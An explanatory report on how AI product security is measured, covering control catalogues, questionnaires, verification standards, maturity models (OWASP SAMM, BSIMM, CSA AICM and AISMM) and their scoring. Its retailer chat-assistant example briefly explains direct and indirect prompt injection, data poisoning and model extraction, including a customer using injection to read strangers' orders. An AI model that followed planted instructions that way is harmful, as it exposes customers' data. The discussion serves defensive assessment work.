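# Measuring the Security of AI Products with Shared Control Catalogues and Maturity Scores

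## What do a control, a checklist and a maturity level each measure?

Organisations that build or use AI products can check the products' security against published lists of safeguards, answer standard questionnaires about it, and rate themselves on staged scales. An AI product here is a system that someone sells or uses for a purpose that depends on a trained model. It includes the model and the data, prompts, tools and ordinary software around it. A control is a safeguard that somebody can check, such as a restriction on who may read the file containing the model's weights (its learned parameters).

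Most of these tools appeared in 2025 and 2026. Two non-profits publish many of them. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a community that writes free security guidance for software developers. The Cloud Security Alliance does similar work for cloud computing. Both borrowed heavily from models that software security teams have used since about 2008.

One firm reports that it has most of the listed controls in place, another that its product meets Level 2, and a third that it has reached Level 3. These results measure different things, and none directly measures how hard the firm would be to attack, though a customer could easily read them all that way.

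### A customer-service assistant and three attacks on it

Suppose an online retailer puts a chat assistant on its website, using a model it rents from a provider instead of training its own. Each customer's message goes to the provider's servers along with the retailer's standing instructions, and an answer comes back. The retailer has also given the assistant a tool that reads order records, including names, addresses and purchases, so that it can handle questions about late parcels.

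In a prompt injection, an attacker gets text into the model's input, and the model follows it as if the retailer had written it. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, distinguishes direct injection, where the attacker types into the chat, from indirect injection, where the attacker plants the text in something the assistant will read later, such as the delivery note on an order. In data poisoning, an attacker controls part of the data from which a model learns. Here that is mostly the model provider's problem, unless the retailer trains the model further on old chats, which contain text written by customers. Model theft means copying a model without permission, either by taking its files or by querying it until the answers reveal enough to reconstruct parts of it. NIST calls an attack that recovers a model's architecture or parameters "model extraction".

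In August 2026, prompt injection ranked first for the third year running on OWASP's list of the ten main risks for applications built on large language models. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, it would not have made the list on recorded incidents alone. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to stop injection, so few clean cases reach a public database. That may well be right, but the count would also be low if practitioners overrated the risk.

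The practical advice is the same either way. In the announcement from OWASP (2026), Steve Wilson, who founded the list, recommended that security teams assume AI will sometimes be fooled and put enforceable limits on what it can access and do. For the retailer, this suggests a rule outside the model that makes the order tool return only the signed-in customer's records, whatever the model requests. The rule doesn't prevent an injection, but it stops a customer who succeeds with one from reading a stranger's address.

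### Four instruments

That one rule turns up in a different guise in each of the four kinds of instrument.

| Instrument | Question it answers | What it would contain about the order-records rule |
|---|---|---|
| Control catalogue | What should be in place? | An entry requiring that an AI tool reach only the data its user may see |
| Questionnaire | What does the organisation report having in place? | A "yes", with a note on how the tool checks the customer's identity |
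| Verification standard | What can a tester confirm? | A test: sign in as one customer, try to obtain another's order, record what happens |
| Maturity model | How consistently does the organisation carry out its practices? | A description of whether every team that connects a model to customer data applies such a rule, and whether anyone notices when a team doesn't |

People call the first three "checklists" more or less interchangeably, which hides a lot.

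A control catalogue is a published, numbered list of controls that many organisations can use. It becomes a measurement only when someone marks which controls are in place. It also assigns responsibility for them. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* (2025), or AICM, has separate guidelines for five roles, including the model provider, which trains the model, and the application provider, which builds a product on top of it. The retailer is an application provider. It can write the order-records rule itself, but it depends on the firm it rents from for most protection against poisoning.

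A questionnaire turns the catalogue into a record of answers. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026) matches a control such as "Establish audit policies" with a question, "Are audit policies reviewed annually?", and includes a section where the respondent justifies the answer and supplies evidence. Strictly, the finished form measures what the respondent states. The retailer's "yes" might come from the engineer who wrote the order tool, or from a sales manager who assumes the engineer thought of it. The catalogue has grown to 247 control objectives in 18 domains, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026), and one person in a firm of any size probably couldn't answer for all of them first-hand.

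The requirements in a verification standard are worded more strictly, so that a tester can find each one true or false of a particular system. One of the 191 requirements in OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* reads "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." These credentials are the keys an AI program uses to prove its identity. According to its preface, the standard excludes "subjective or aspirational guidance" and includes only requirements that can be verified through testing, inspection or audit.

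This is an improvement over a questionnaire. In *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, Beard argues that a board can approve an AI policy and a procurement team can collect suppliers' assurances without anyone having shown that a control works. Beard's employer, LRQA, sells security testing and so has an interest in making this argument, but it is sound. Still, a pass shows only that the product meets the requirement tested. An assistant that meets the requirement on credentials has keys that change on schedule, but a thief might still do a lot of damage with a stolen key before the next change. OWASP also limits the standard to risks specific to AI, so the assistant could pass every requirement while the retailer's ordinary login page had a security flaw.

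A maturity model describes, in stages, how consistently and widely an organisation carries out its security practices, and a maturity level is one of those stages. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)* (2026) has five levels, from Initial to Efficient. One indicator of Level 2 is that staff reconcile three sources of information by hand. This is not a recommended goal, and the Alliance deliberately keeps such items out of its catalogue. The maturity model includes it because it distinguishes organisations that have a repeatable routine from those that have gone further and properly defined one. The Alliance intends an indicator only to suggest that an organisation meeting it is probably at or near that level.

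A maturity level describes what a firm does, and using it to measure security assumes that those activities make the firm's products more secure. In *The Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM)*, an early model of this kind for software, McGraw, Chess and Migues wrote that they would have liked a common metric showing that software security was improving, but found none that all nine firms they studied shared. They recorded what firms do instead, assuming that it makes their software safer. The firms firmly believed that the activities helped.

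The word "level" means different things in AISVS and AISMM. In AISVS, a level is a set of requirements, chosen according to how much depends on the system. OWASP recommends Level 2 for customer-facing AI and for systems that process personal data, so the retailer should aim for Level 2 for its assistant. In AISMM, a level is a stage in an organisation's development. An organisation at Level 1 has no AI-specific capabilities, so Level 2 is the lowest stage at which there is anything to measure. "We are at Level 2" could therefore be a respectable result for a product or an early stage for a company, and readers can't tell which without the name of the instrument.

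### The product and the programme

That last example mixes up two objects of assessment as well as two scales. The assistant is a single product. The retailer's security programme is the people, rules and processes that protect all of its systems, which might also include a forecasting model in the warehouse and the coding assistants its developers use. The Cloud Security Alliance is blunt about this: AISMM rates the programme, and it does not answer whether a particular AI project is secure. For that question the Alliance refers readers to its catalogue and questionnaire. (An organisation can apply AISMM's indicators to a single deployment, and many would be useful there, but the Alliance did not design them for it.)

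Suppose the retailer has a good programme, with a register of approved models, a committee that reviews risky uses, and security staff who have rehearsed their response to a prompt injection. Then the team behind the assistant, in a hurry, connects the order tool through a database account that can read every order. Any customer who persuades the model to misuse that access can now look up other customers' orders. A good programme ought to make that mistake rarer and reveal it sooner, but the rating summarises many systems, and an attacker needs to compromise only one. The rating may also leave some systems out altogether. The Alliance describes companies that approved pilots of AI agents before the security team had seen the purchase request, and a marketing employee who set up an agent platform over a weekend.

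An organisation with low maturity can also produce a secure product. In *Capability Maturity Model for Software, Version 1.1*, Paulk, Curtis and colleagues (1993) observed that even undisciplined organisations produce some excellent software, generally through "the heroic efforts of a dedicated team". At a retailer with no AI policy, one careful engineer could write the order-records rule properly, and the assistant would pass a demanding test. The result would be accurate for that assistant but poor evidence about the retailer's next one because, as Paulk and colleagues noted, repeating such a success depends on having the same people available again.

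A good AISMM rating also doesn't show that a company's ordinary security is sound, because the model assumes that programme is already in place and rates only what AI adds to it. If someone steals an employee's password and downloads the order database, the assistant plays no part in the attack, so AISMM doesn't measure the defences against it.

### Who does the assessing

In a self-assessment, an organisation answers the questions about itself. The *Self-Assessment Tool* (2026) from the SANS Institute, a company that trains security staff, is among the lightest, with 15 questions that take roughly ten minutes and lead to a maturity stage. On the question about AI agents' access, an organisation reaches Stage 3 if every agent has its own identity, limited access and a documented human owner. Respondents who can describe what they do but can't point to a document, policy or metric should give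 themselves a 2 at most, a sensible rule that only the respondents themselves can enforce.

In a third-party assessment, an outside body examines the evidence and reaches its own result. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) has arrangements for both self-assessment and third-party assessment. The CSA says an organisation earns Level 1 of its STAR for AI scheme by completing the AI-CAIQ about itself and submitting it to a public registry. "Level" here does not mean a maturity level. In October 2026 the CSA also published a guide for firms that want accreditation to carry out STAR for AI assessments of others.

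Often, a large customer sends the retailer's model provider a questionnaire and files the answers. Although the questions come from outside, the provider answers them itself, so this remains a self-assessment until the customer examines some evidence.

The purpose of an assessment matters as well as who performs it. Paulk and colleagues distinguished two procedures that both used trained teams and the same underlying model. One helped an organisation find its own weaknesses and win support for fixing them, and the other helped a buyer identify qualified contractors. Employees have good reason to admit a weakness when doing so may bring money to fix it, but less reason when it may lose their organisation a contract.

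### Who uses the results

Security managers mostly want to know what to do next. The Cloud Security Alliance gives "Reach Level 4 in Security Monitoring within 12 months" as an example of a usable goal, and a maturity model suits that kind of planning. The Alliance also warns that there is no correct level and that very few organisations should try for Level 5 in every category. Boards want to know what the security programme is doing about AI, preferably in a form they can compare with last year's. A maturity level for each category gives them that, whereas a list of 191 test results would not.

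Buyers have a narrower concern about whether this product will expose their data. A supplier's maturity level is weak evidence of that, for the reasons above, and OWASP suggests that buyers cite specific AISVS requirements when they evaluate a vendor. Regulators need to establish whether a firm has met particular legal duties. AICM comes with a table linking its controls to the EU's AI Act, which helps both regulators and the firm. After a leak, regulators would also want records. The SANS Institute asks, among other things, whether an organisation can produce an audit trail from a human's authorisation to an agent's action.

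The four instruments probably serve insurers worst. To price cover for the retailer, an insurer needs to estimate how often an assistant like this one leaks data and what a leak would cost, but none of the instruments produces a probability or a sum of money. The SANS tool includes a question about quantifying AI risk, but an organisation needs to have adopted a quantitative method only from Stage 4 of five.

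### From contractors to chatbots

In 1986 the US government wanted a way to judge the firms that wrote its software, and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University began work on one with help from MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. The institute released a questionnaire in 1987 and the Capability Maturity Model, which has five levels, in 1991. By 1993 Paulk and colleagues were complaining that people too often mistook the questionnaire for "the model". Maturity models for software security appeared at the end of the 2000s. Pravir Chandra created OpenSAMM, as *From OpenSAMM to HAIAMM* recounts, and it became OWASP's SAMM, which prescribes practices and scores them. BSIMM followed in March 2009 with a record of 110 activities observed at nine firms, and that October Dark Reading (2009) carried the announcement of a web version to which firms reported their own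 data. An early AI maturity model from MITRE rated how well an organisation was adopting AI, but security was not among its six pillars. Security became more prominent in 2025, with the release of AICM in July and OWASP's AI Maturity Assessment (AIMA) in August. Tripwire, a security company, describes AIMA as an adaptation of SAMM. Cycode's *5 AI Security Maturity Models Compared* (2026) dates the SANS model and AISMM to May 2026, and an AI adoption model from Accenture and the Software Engineering Institute to that June. OWASP SAMM's *Navigating the AI Frontier* (2026) describes AI applications as "still fundamentally software", with new risks that come from their training data.

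## How do software security maturity models turn practices into a score?

SAMM and BSIMM both descend from Chandra's OpenSAMM, and OWASP found that many activities in one have a direct equivalent in the other. They differ in how their activities are chosen. SAMM is a prescriptive model that lists what its creators think an organisation that makes software should do, and the score reflects how much of this the organisation does. BSIMM is descriptive. Its assessors interview firms, record what they do about software security, and report how common each activity is. A firm can count how many of those activities it carries out, but BSIMM includes no instruction to carry out more.

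### Ninety questions

OWASP divides the work of making software into five business functions, each with three security practices.

| Business function | Security practices |
|---|---|
| Governance | Strategy and Metrics; Policy and Compliance; Education and Guidance |
| Design | Threat Assessment; Security Requirements; Secure Architecture |
| Implementation | Secure Build; Secure Deployment; Defect Management |
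| Verification | Architecture Assessment; Requirements-driven Testing; Security Testing |
| Operations | Incident Management; Environment Management; Operational Management |

Each practice has two streams, which cover different aspects of it, and each stream has one activity at each of three maturity levels. In the Secure Build practice, for example, one stream covers the build process, which turns source code into a finished program, and the other covers software dependencies, the outside components that developers use in their code. There are five functions with three practices each, which makes 90 activities in total, each with one question.

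In the build stream, Level 1 means writing the process down, Level 2 means automating it, and Level 3 means making a build fail if the program falls short of a security baseline. The Level 1 question is "Is your full build process formally described?" OWASP lists five criteria for judging the answer: the firm has enough information to recreate the build, keeps the documentation up to date, stores it where people can get at it, hardens the tools used in the build, and produces checksums, which are short codes that later show whether anyone has altered the finished files. The respondent picks one of four answers: no, yes for some applications, yes for at least half, or yes for most or all.

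These answers measure the share of applications that an activity covers. Suppose the retailer has ten applications and has documented the build for all except the chat assistant. It can still answer "most or all" and get the full score.

The answer options also overlap. Seven applications out of ten is both "at least half" and, in ordinary English, "most", and the higher answer earns twice as much. OWASP's *SAMM Assessment Guide* says that the questions leave some room for interpretation, so answers may be inconsistent between teams. It is also unclear how to answer for an application that meets four of the five criteria. OWASP's *Step 2*, a page of advice on running an assessment, recommends deciding in advance whether to award partial credit and documenting any judgement calls.

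### From answers to a rating

The four answers are worth 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1, as OWASP's *SAMM Scoring* explains. Fucci, Alégroth and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating software security maturity using OWASP SAMM*, give the formula for a practice's rating. If $A_m$ and $B_m$ are the answers in the two streams at level $m$, then

$$\text{Rating} = \sum_{m=1}^{3} \frac{A_m + B_m}{2}$$

A practice's score is the mean of the two answers at each level, added up across the three levels. It lies between 0 and 3. The retailer's Secure Build practice might be scored as follows.

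| Level | Build process (stream A) | Software dependencies (stream B) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Documented for most or all applications: 1 | Current list of components for at least half: 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 2 | Automated for at least half: 0.5 | Staff assess and handle the risks for some: 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 3 | No enforced security checks: 0 | No blocking of builds with vulnerable components: 0 | 0 |
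| **Rating** | | | **1.125** |

Adding up each stream first gives the same answer: the streams score 1.5 and 0.75, and their mean is 1.125.

A function's score is the mean of its three practices, and the overall score is the mean of the five functions. Because every function has the same number of parts, the overall score equals the sum of all 90 answers divided by 30, so one question can change it by at most 0.033. The Level 1 question about documenting the build counts as much as the Level 3 question about stopping a vulnerable build.

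Before version 1.5, OWASP set the base number for a practice at the highest level the organisation had reached by completing the levels in order. OWASP (2017) changed the rule to give credit for all the related work in a practice, partly to spare assessors awkward discussions about whether to mark an answer yes or no. That seems fairer, but a rating of 1 no longer identifies which level a firm has completed. A firm gets a 1 if it has fully carried out both Level 1 activities and nothing else, or if it has skipped Level 1 and fully carried out both Level 2 activities. Under the old rule, the second firm's base number would have been 0.

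In practice, organisations sometimes report carrying out a later activity without the earlier one it depends on. OWASP's *SAMM Benchmark Top 10 Lessons Learned* (2024), a presentation on scores that organisations had contributed, marks as surprising the finding that they did not define performance indicators for their security programmes but did use such indicators to improve them.

### What averaging hides

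In OWASP's own example of a misleading average, three practices score 0, 3 and 3. Their mean of 2 suggests high maturity overall, but the zero might be in something critical, such as secure builds. If the retailer's zero were there, an attacker with access to the build tools could add code to every program it releases, and top scores for training and policy would do little to prevent that.

Reporting all fifteen ratings instead of the mean would show the zero, and the assessor has to work them out anyway. This only partly solves the problem, because each rating is itself the mean of two streams. A firm that has an excellent build process but doesn't know which outside components its programs contain would get 3 for one stream and 0 for the other, so 1.5 for Secure Build. OWASP notes that averaging makes more sense when the practices are closely related. These two streams are about as closely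 related as any parts of SAMM, and their average still hides a serious gap.

Averaging over people has the same problem. Fucci and colleagues ran a SAMM assessment two ways at a company that builds a platform for banks and mobile operators. The company's security team lead was one of the four authors. First, 17 employees in five kinds of role each filled in the questionnaire, taking 49 minutes on average. Then seven employees, three of whom had also done the survey, discussed the company's practices for about three hours, and a researcher answered the 90 questions from the discussion.

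Secure Deployment was the only practice on which all the roles seemed to agree, with a rating of about 1. Testers rated Requirements-driven Testing at 2, while managers rated it at 1 or lower. Fucci and colleagues point out that managers could easily have spent money improving a practice that was already fairly mature.

The survey and the discussion gave identical ratings for some practices, including Security Testing, but differed by a point on Threat Assessment and on Secure Architecture. The discussion gave the lower rating for most practices. Fucci and colleagues call the differences modest and recommend the survey as an inexpensive alternative. That seems right for finding weak spots, but a point is a third of the scale and the comparison covers a single company, so I would not put much weight on the decimal places in a SAMM score.

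### Targets and percentages

A low score, such as 1.2, can also be the right one for an organisation. SAMM has a stream on the security of suppliers who develop software for the firm. If the retailer outsources no development, it can either claim full marks for practices it doesn't carry out or accept three zeros. OWASP considers both options unsatisfactory. It also complains of "score chasing", where organisations pursue high scores instead of dealing with the risks they face.

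OWASP asks each organisation to set a target for each of the 90 activities, based on its own risks, and to measure how far it falls short. In OWASP's example, a team has documented the build for some of its applications (0.25 points), knows the dependencies of most of them (1 point), and does nothing else in Secure Build. Its rating is 0.625. Its targets for the six activities add up to 3.5 points, and its shortfalls add up to 2.25. "Percent to target" is therefore 1 − 2.25/3.5, or 36%. Exceeding the target for one activity does not offset a shortfall in another.

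A related measure, "progress to date", divides the rise in the rating since the first assessment by the planned rise. The team planned to go from 0.625 to 1.75. After three months it has reached 1.25, which is about 56% of the planned rise.

Unlike percent to target, this formula counts unplanned work. Suppose the team had spent those three months enforcing security checks on every build, for which its target was zero. Its rating would have risen to 1.125 and its progress to 44%, but its percent to target would have stayed at 36%. OWASP also suggests using percent to target to compare teams with quite different appetites for risk. That comparison shows how far each team has got with its own plan, so a team with an undemanding plan will reach 100% sooner.

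### How good is 1.44?

Most organisations still want to know how they compare with others. OWASP released its first SAMM benchmark in June 2024, with 25 assessments, and an update with 30 that September. The mean overall score in the update was 1.44 out of 3, or about 43 of the 90 available points.

| Business function | Mean score | What OWASP found |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 1.81 | Large firms invest heavily in running their systems, and small firms did fairly well too |
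| Design | 1.50 | Large firms manage their vendors and technology well |
| Implementation | 1.46 | Many firms let a build go ahead despite known vulnerabilities, and few sign their builds |
| Governance | 1.35 | Large firms are strong on policy and compliance, while small ones rely on informal knowledge |
| Verification | 1.12 | Firms rarely tune their testing tools or feed the results of penetration tests into wider improvements |

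These firms did worst at Verification, which covers the testing and review that check whether their other security work succeeded. OWASP notes that many of them specify security requirements but never systematically check that the code meets them.

The benchmark also offers a rough test of whether SAMM's levels are in a sensible order. OWASP reported that nine of the ten highest-scoring questions were from Level 1 and most of the ten lowest were from Level 3. One exception was randomised testing, in which a tool feeds a program unexpected input to see if it breaks. Few organisations did this, although it is a Level 1 activity.

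The average score of 1.44 is a poor benchmark for a small firm because most of the assessments came from large multinationals. OWASP doubts that 30 randomly chosen companies would average close to 1.44, and practitioners told it that they see significantly lower scores, particularly at smaller companies. Outside experts carried out more than 80% of the assessments, and their scores were higher than self-assessed ones, so a small firm that scores itself can't compare its result directly with the average.

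Small firms also had a different profile, scoring relatively well in Operations and Implementation but badly in Governance, where a company of twenty people may have little need for the formal structures that a multinational requires. OWASP would like to let a bank compare itself with banks of similar size in the same region, but with 30 assessments such a group would be so small that readers might identify its members. The September update breaks the results down by company size, but each group contains few assessments.

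OWASP's *From Maturity to Mastery* (2026), a conference presentation from June, reports that the collection had grown to 68 entries by November 2025. This is more than double the 30 used to calculate the 1.44, but short of the 100 that OWASP's *Unlocking New Insights in Application Security* gives as the goal. In July 2026 the benchmark's page still listed the September 2024 release as the latest. Until the data include many more small firms, a small firm will probably learn more by comparing its score with its own previous score than with the benchmark.

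### Counting what firms do

BSIMM began as a comparison between firms. OWASP's *Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM) compared to Software Assurance Maturity Model* quotes BSIMM's creators, who compare their work to visiting a neighbourhood and reporting how many houses have robot vacuum cleaners, without concluding that every house should have one.

*Exploring the Shift in Security Responsibility*, by Weir, Migues and Williams, describes how a BSIMM assessment works. Migues is one of BSIMM's creators. A firm can take part only if it has a software security group, a team of specialists responsible for software security across the organisation. Assessors hold about 20 interviews with the group's leader, its members, and people in development whose work involves security. They decide whether the firm does enough of each activity to earn credit, and calibrate their decisions against those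 for other firms. The firm receives a scorecard that compares it with similar organisations.

BSIMM allows two possible answers for each activity, compared with SAMM's four, and a firm's score is the number of activities it carries out. Black Duck's *Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM)*, a datasheet from the security company that runs the model, contains the full results of the fifteenth edition, BSIMM15, for 128 activities at 121 firms. The most common activity, at 111 firms, was having an incident response process or working with the people who run one. The counts give a mean of about 47 activities per firm, and the most common range was 31 to 40.

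BSIMM also has levels, but they reflect how often assessors see an activity, from common at Level 1 to rare at Level 3. A Level 3 activity in BSIMM is therefore not necessarily more advanced, whereas Level 3 in SAMM means mastery at scale.

Black Duck published the current edition, BSIMM16, in January 2026. It covers 111 organisations that together have about 91,200 applications and 223,700 developers (Black Duck, 2026). For the first time, the model's structure did not change from the previous edition. AI was the main influence on firms' priorities.

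BSIMM suits small firms no better than SAMM's benchmark does, because its participating organisations average about 2,000 developers each. The typical participant is large too, though a few very large firms can raise an average like this. Among the 211 companies that Weir and colleagues studied, assessed between 2008 and 2020, the median had 800 developers and a security group of six. At least 55 were in the Forbes Global 2000, a list of the world's largest public companies.

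### Common activities and effective ones

BSIMM documents what organisations do, but its method can't show that those activities work. Its founders only assumed that the activities make software safer, and assessors don't record whether a firm had fewer vulnerabilities or breaches as a result. When BSIMM's third edition came out, SAFECode, an industry group that publishes advice on secure development, pointed out that the model doesn't weigh which practices are more effective. Black Duck's article on BSIMM16 says the model documents what organisations do "rather than prescribing what organizations should do", but ends by recommending it as a guide to "what's proven to work".

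The popularity of a practice is weak evidence of whether it works, as awareness training shows. All nine firms in the first BSIMM trained their staff in software security, but Black Duck reported that only 51.2% of firms in BSIMM15 did, the lowest rate so far. The fall would look the same whether firms dropped the training because it didn't work, replaced it with something better, or cut it to save money. It could also come from a change in the firms taking part, since the original nine were enthusiasts and many later participants were not.

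Weir and colleagues make the best case for copying common activities. They identified a "starter pack" of 11 activities, each in use at 61% or more of the companies, and argued that because many of these companies were pioneers in software security, their approaches are probably good ones to follow. Starting where Microsoft and Visa did is a reasonable first guess for a firm that has no evidence of its own. But the argument rests on reputation, and large firms also adopt activities because regulators require them or because they can afford them.

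In the same data, the number of activities that security groups carried out rose with the number of security specialists, counting both the central group and interested developers in other teams (a correlation of 0.69 with the logarithm of their number). This explains about 48% of the variation, which is still a large share. Weir and colleagues give the figure as 69%, but that is the correlation itself, which has to be squared to get the share explained. A high BSIMM count may therefore partly measure headcount, and hiring more specialists to raise the count would not show that a firm's software is safer.

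SAMM's prescriptions have the same problem. Its activities reflect the judgement of experienced volunteers, and a SAMM score contains no more information about breaches than a BSIMM count does. But SAMM can include an activity because those volunteers think it matters, even if firms haven't yet adopted it as a distinct activity. For example, SAMM has a whole stream on managing secrets, such as the passwords and keys that programs use to reach other systems. BSIMM mentions secrets only in passing, under other activities. OWASP attributes this to BSIMM's descriptive method, since firms seldom treat secrets as a separate effort that assessors could observe. BSIMM also includes an activity that SAMM lacks, which is using the firm's security work in its external marketing. Of the 121 firms in BSIMM15, 23 did this. OWASP thinks the activity might be worth adding to SAMM, because staff may take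 more pride in security when their employer advertises it.

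## What do the shared control catalogues and questionnaires for AI contain?

AICM, the Cloud Security Alliance's catalogue for AI, grew out of its Cloud Controls Matrix, much as AIMA grew out of SAMM. The Alliance wrote the earlier catalogue for companies that provide computing over the internet, then added controls for AI. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) describes the current version, which includes the whole cloud catalogue. Seventeen of AICM's 18 domains, or subject areas, come from that catalogue, one of them under a new name, and only Model Security is new.

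### Old controls and new ones

Much of AICM would therefore look familiar to anyone who has run a data centre. The logging domain includes controls on keeping clocks accurate (LOG-06) and recording physical access (LOG-13). It also includes LOG-15 and LOG-16, under which an organisation logs everything that goes into and comes out of its AI models. An investigation could need both kinds of control. If one of the online retailer's customers used a prompt injection to read other people's orders, investigators would want to find the malicious message, and they would need accurate clocks to match it with the order database's records.

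The mixture also makes the total a poor measure of AI security. A firm could have 234 of the catalogue's 247 controls in place, or 95%, and lack all 13 controls in the Model Security domain. It would still have some AI controls, because other domains contain them too, but a supplier that reports 95% should list the controls it lacks.

The catalogue is a spreadsheet, and the Alliance attaches five attributes to each control so that users can sort it. Catteddu (2025), in *Introducing the CSA AI Controls Matrix*, lists their possible values:

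- **Control type:** specific to AI, specific to cloud computing, or relevant to both.
- **Ownership:** which of the companies involved is responsible, alone or jointly.
- **Architecture:** the physical, network, compute, storage, application or data layer.
- **Lifecycle:** preparation, development, evaluation, deployment, delivery or retirement.
- **Threat:** one of nine categories, including data poisoning, model theft, sensitive data disclosure and insecure supply chains.

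The retailer could use these to find, for example, the AI-specific controls that it owns and that apply once the chat assistant is live. Sorting by threat is harder because prompt injection, the first item on OWASP's list of risks, is not one of the nine categories. An injection that leaks customers' addresses might belong under model manipulation, sensitive data disclosure or insecure apps and plugins, so a team that filtered by only one of these could miss controls it needs.

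### Who owns a control

The Cloud Security Alliance defines five roles in the supply chain for an AI product.

| Role | What it does | In the retailer's case |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Trains and distributes models | The firm that trained the assistant's model |
| Orchestrated service provider | Runs a platform that connects models to a business's systems and governs their use | The platform through which the retailer reaches the model, if it uses one |
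| Application provider | Builds a product for end users on top of a model | The retailer |
| AI customer | Uses AI products and services that others supply | The retailer again, for its developers' coding assistants |
| Cloud service provider | Supplies the underlying computing infrastructure | The company whose data centres run the model |

A company can have several roles at once, and these can differ between products. The retailer therefore has to work out its responsibilities separately for the assistant and the coding tools.

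Dividing responsibility in this way spares the retailer from answering for a training process it has never seen, but it doesn't make that process safer. The model provider may not have carried out the training controls that the retailer marked as the provider's job. The retailer therefore needs the provider's own answers as well, and a shared questionnaire gives both firms the same list of controls to work from.

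### The Model Security domain

The thirteen Model Security controls mostly concern the model as a file that people make, store and pass on. The first two cover securing the training pipeline (MDS-01) and scanning the model's files for vulnerabilities and attacks (MDS-02). Later controls cover checks that nobody has altered the model (MDS-08), digital signatures (MDS-09), and safe formats for saving it (MDS-13). The format matters because some file formats can carry hidden code that runs when somebody loads the model.

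Under control MDS-06, an organisation assesses which attacks threaten each of its models, and under MDS-07 it hardens the models against those attacks. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) tell auditors to look for test results showing that the hardening worked and to check that somebody has approved any resulting loss of performance. The second check is sensible because a model that refuses every unusual request would be hard to attack but of little use to customers.

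Three more of the security domain's 13 controls, MDS-03 to MDS-05, concern documentation. They matter to the retailer because it can't inspect the model and has to rely on what the provider writes about its limits. MDS-05 requires a check that the documents match the current model. The remaining controls cover monitoring for sudden changes in the model's performance (MDS-10), planning for failures (MDS-11) and the risks of models whose weights are public (MDS-12).

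Bregkou includes prompt injection among the threats that the Model Security domain addresses. None of the domain's 13 controls is specifically about it, although auditors should consider it under MDS-06. The more direct defences are in the application and interface security domain, where AIS-09 covers checking inputs and AIS-15 covers prompt injection itself.

The Alliance is also preparing a Catastrophic Risk Annex to AICM for large-scale and irreversible harms. Security MEA's *CSAI Foundation Advances Efforts to Secure the Agentic Control Plane* describes the annex as covering loss of human oversight and uncontrolled system behaviour, with a focus on what assessors can test in systems already in use. According to Campus Technology's *Cloud Security Alliance Expands Focus on Governance and Assurance for Agentic AI* (2026), work on how to validate the controls is scheduled for October to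 December 2026, pilot assessments for the first half of 2027, and the first public registry entries for the second half.

### One control in full

MDS-09, "Model Signing/Ownership Verification", is one of the more concrete entries. It requires an organisation to sign its models cryptographically and to verify the signature whenever a model changes hands or is loaded from storage. The purpose is to establish where the model came from and who owns it.

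A provider signs a model by using a secret key to compute a short code, called a signature, from the model's file. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed this exact file. If an intruder replaces the weights with an altered version, the signature no longer matches, and the intruder can't make a valid new one without the secret key.

The Alliance gives auditors six steps for checking this control at a model provider:

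1. Examine the documented signing process and confirm that it uses industry-standard algorithms.
2. Assess how the provider protects its secret keys, including who can use them and how often it replaces them.
3. Verify that it signs every version and checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) before release.
4. Review how it gets the public keys to the companies that use the model.
5. Confirm that it has documented the algorithms, the key strengths and the authorities that certify the keys.
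6. Verify that it checks signatures before it deploys or distributes a model.

The sixth step is narrower than the specification. A provider might check the signature once, when it first deploys a model, and then reload the same file from storage whenever a server restarts. If an intruder changed the file between restarts, the change would go unnoticed. The provider would satisfy the sixth step but not the control. An attentive auditor would probably catch this, and the Alliance tells auditors to use their professional judgement, but two auditors following the same steps could reach different results.

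A signature shows only that the model file hasn't changed since the provider signed it. If somebody poisoned the training data beforehand, the signed model is poisoned and every later check will still succeed. No audit step could fix this, so protection has to come from other controls, such as MDS-01.

The retailer sends messages to the provider's servers and never receives the model's file, so it can't check the signature itself and has to ask the provider.

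### From a question to a public listing

The AI-CAIQ turns the catalogue into 320 questions, about 1.3 for each control. Suppose the model provider fills it in. The control on signing requires a yes or no answer, and the provider signs every model it releases, so the answer appears to be yes.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* (2025) advises organisations to define where their responsibility ends and the customer's begins for each relevant control. For example, a provider that runs a model on its own servers can both sign the model and verify the signature, but a customer who downloads the model has to verify the signature itself. The provider could answer "yes" to the same control in both cases, so the customer who downloads the model may not know it has to do this unless the provider explains the difference.

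The organisation then adds its justification and evidence. For signing, these might be the written procedure, a log of recent signatures and a record of when the keys last changed. The Alliance suggests that organisations collect their policies, model documentation and risk assessments before they start the form, which has 320 questions.

Suppose the provider signs its finished models but not the checkpoints it saves during training. It can still answer "yes", because the Alliance accepts that answer for a control with minor gaps if the organisation documents them with a plan and a target date for fixing them. This spares honest respondents from having to choose between a flat "no" and a false "yes". However, a count of the "yes" answers will include some unfinished controls, and the respondent makes the first judgement about which gaps are minor.

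Finally, the provider submits the form to the STAR Registry. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program* page, the registry publishes the submitted documents and the organisation's level and badges. Buyers can therefore read the explanations, which are usually more informative than the badge.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for AI Hub* (2025) is an example. AI Hub adds AI functions to OneShield's platform, including some for insurance claims and billing. It has been on the registry since 4 November 2025, and its listing shows a Level 1 self-assessment on version 1.0.2 of the questionnaire. Version 1.1 came out the following June, so a buyer comparing this listing with a newer one would see answers to slightly different sets of questions.

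### What each STAR level requires

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* describes two levels of STAR for AI, the first of which comes in two versions.

| Designation | What the organisation needs | Who or what checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | A completed AI-CAIQ | No third-party audit |
| Level 1 Valid-AI-ted | A completed AI-CAIQ with a passing score | An automated grader that uses a language model |
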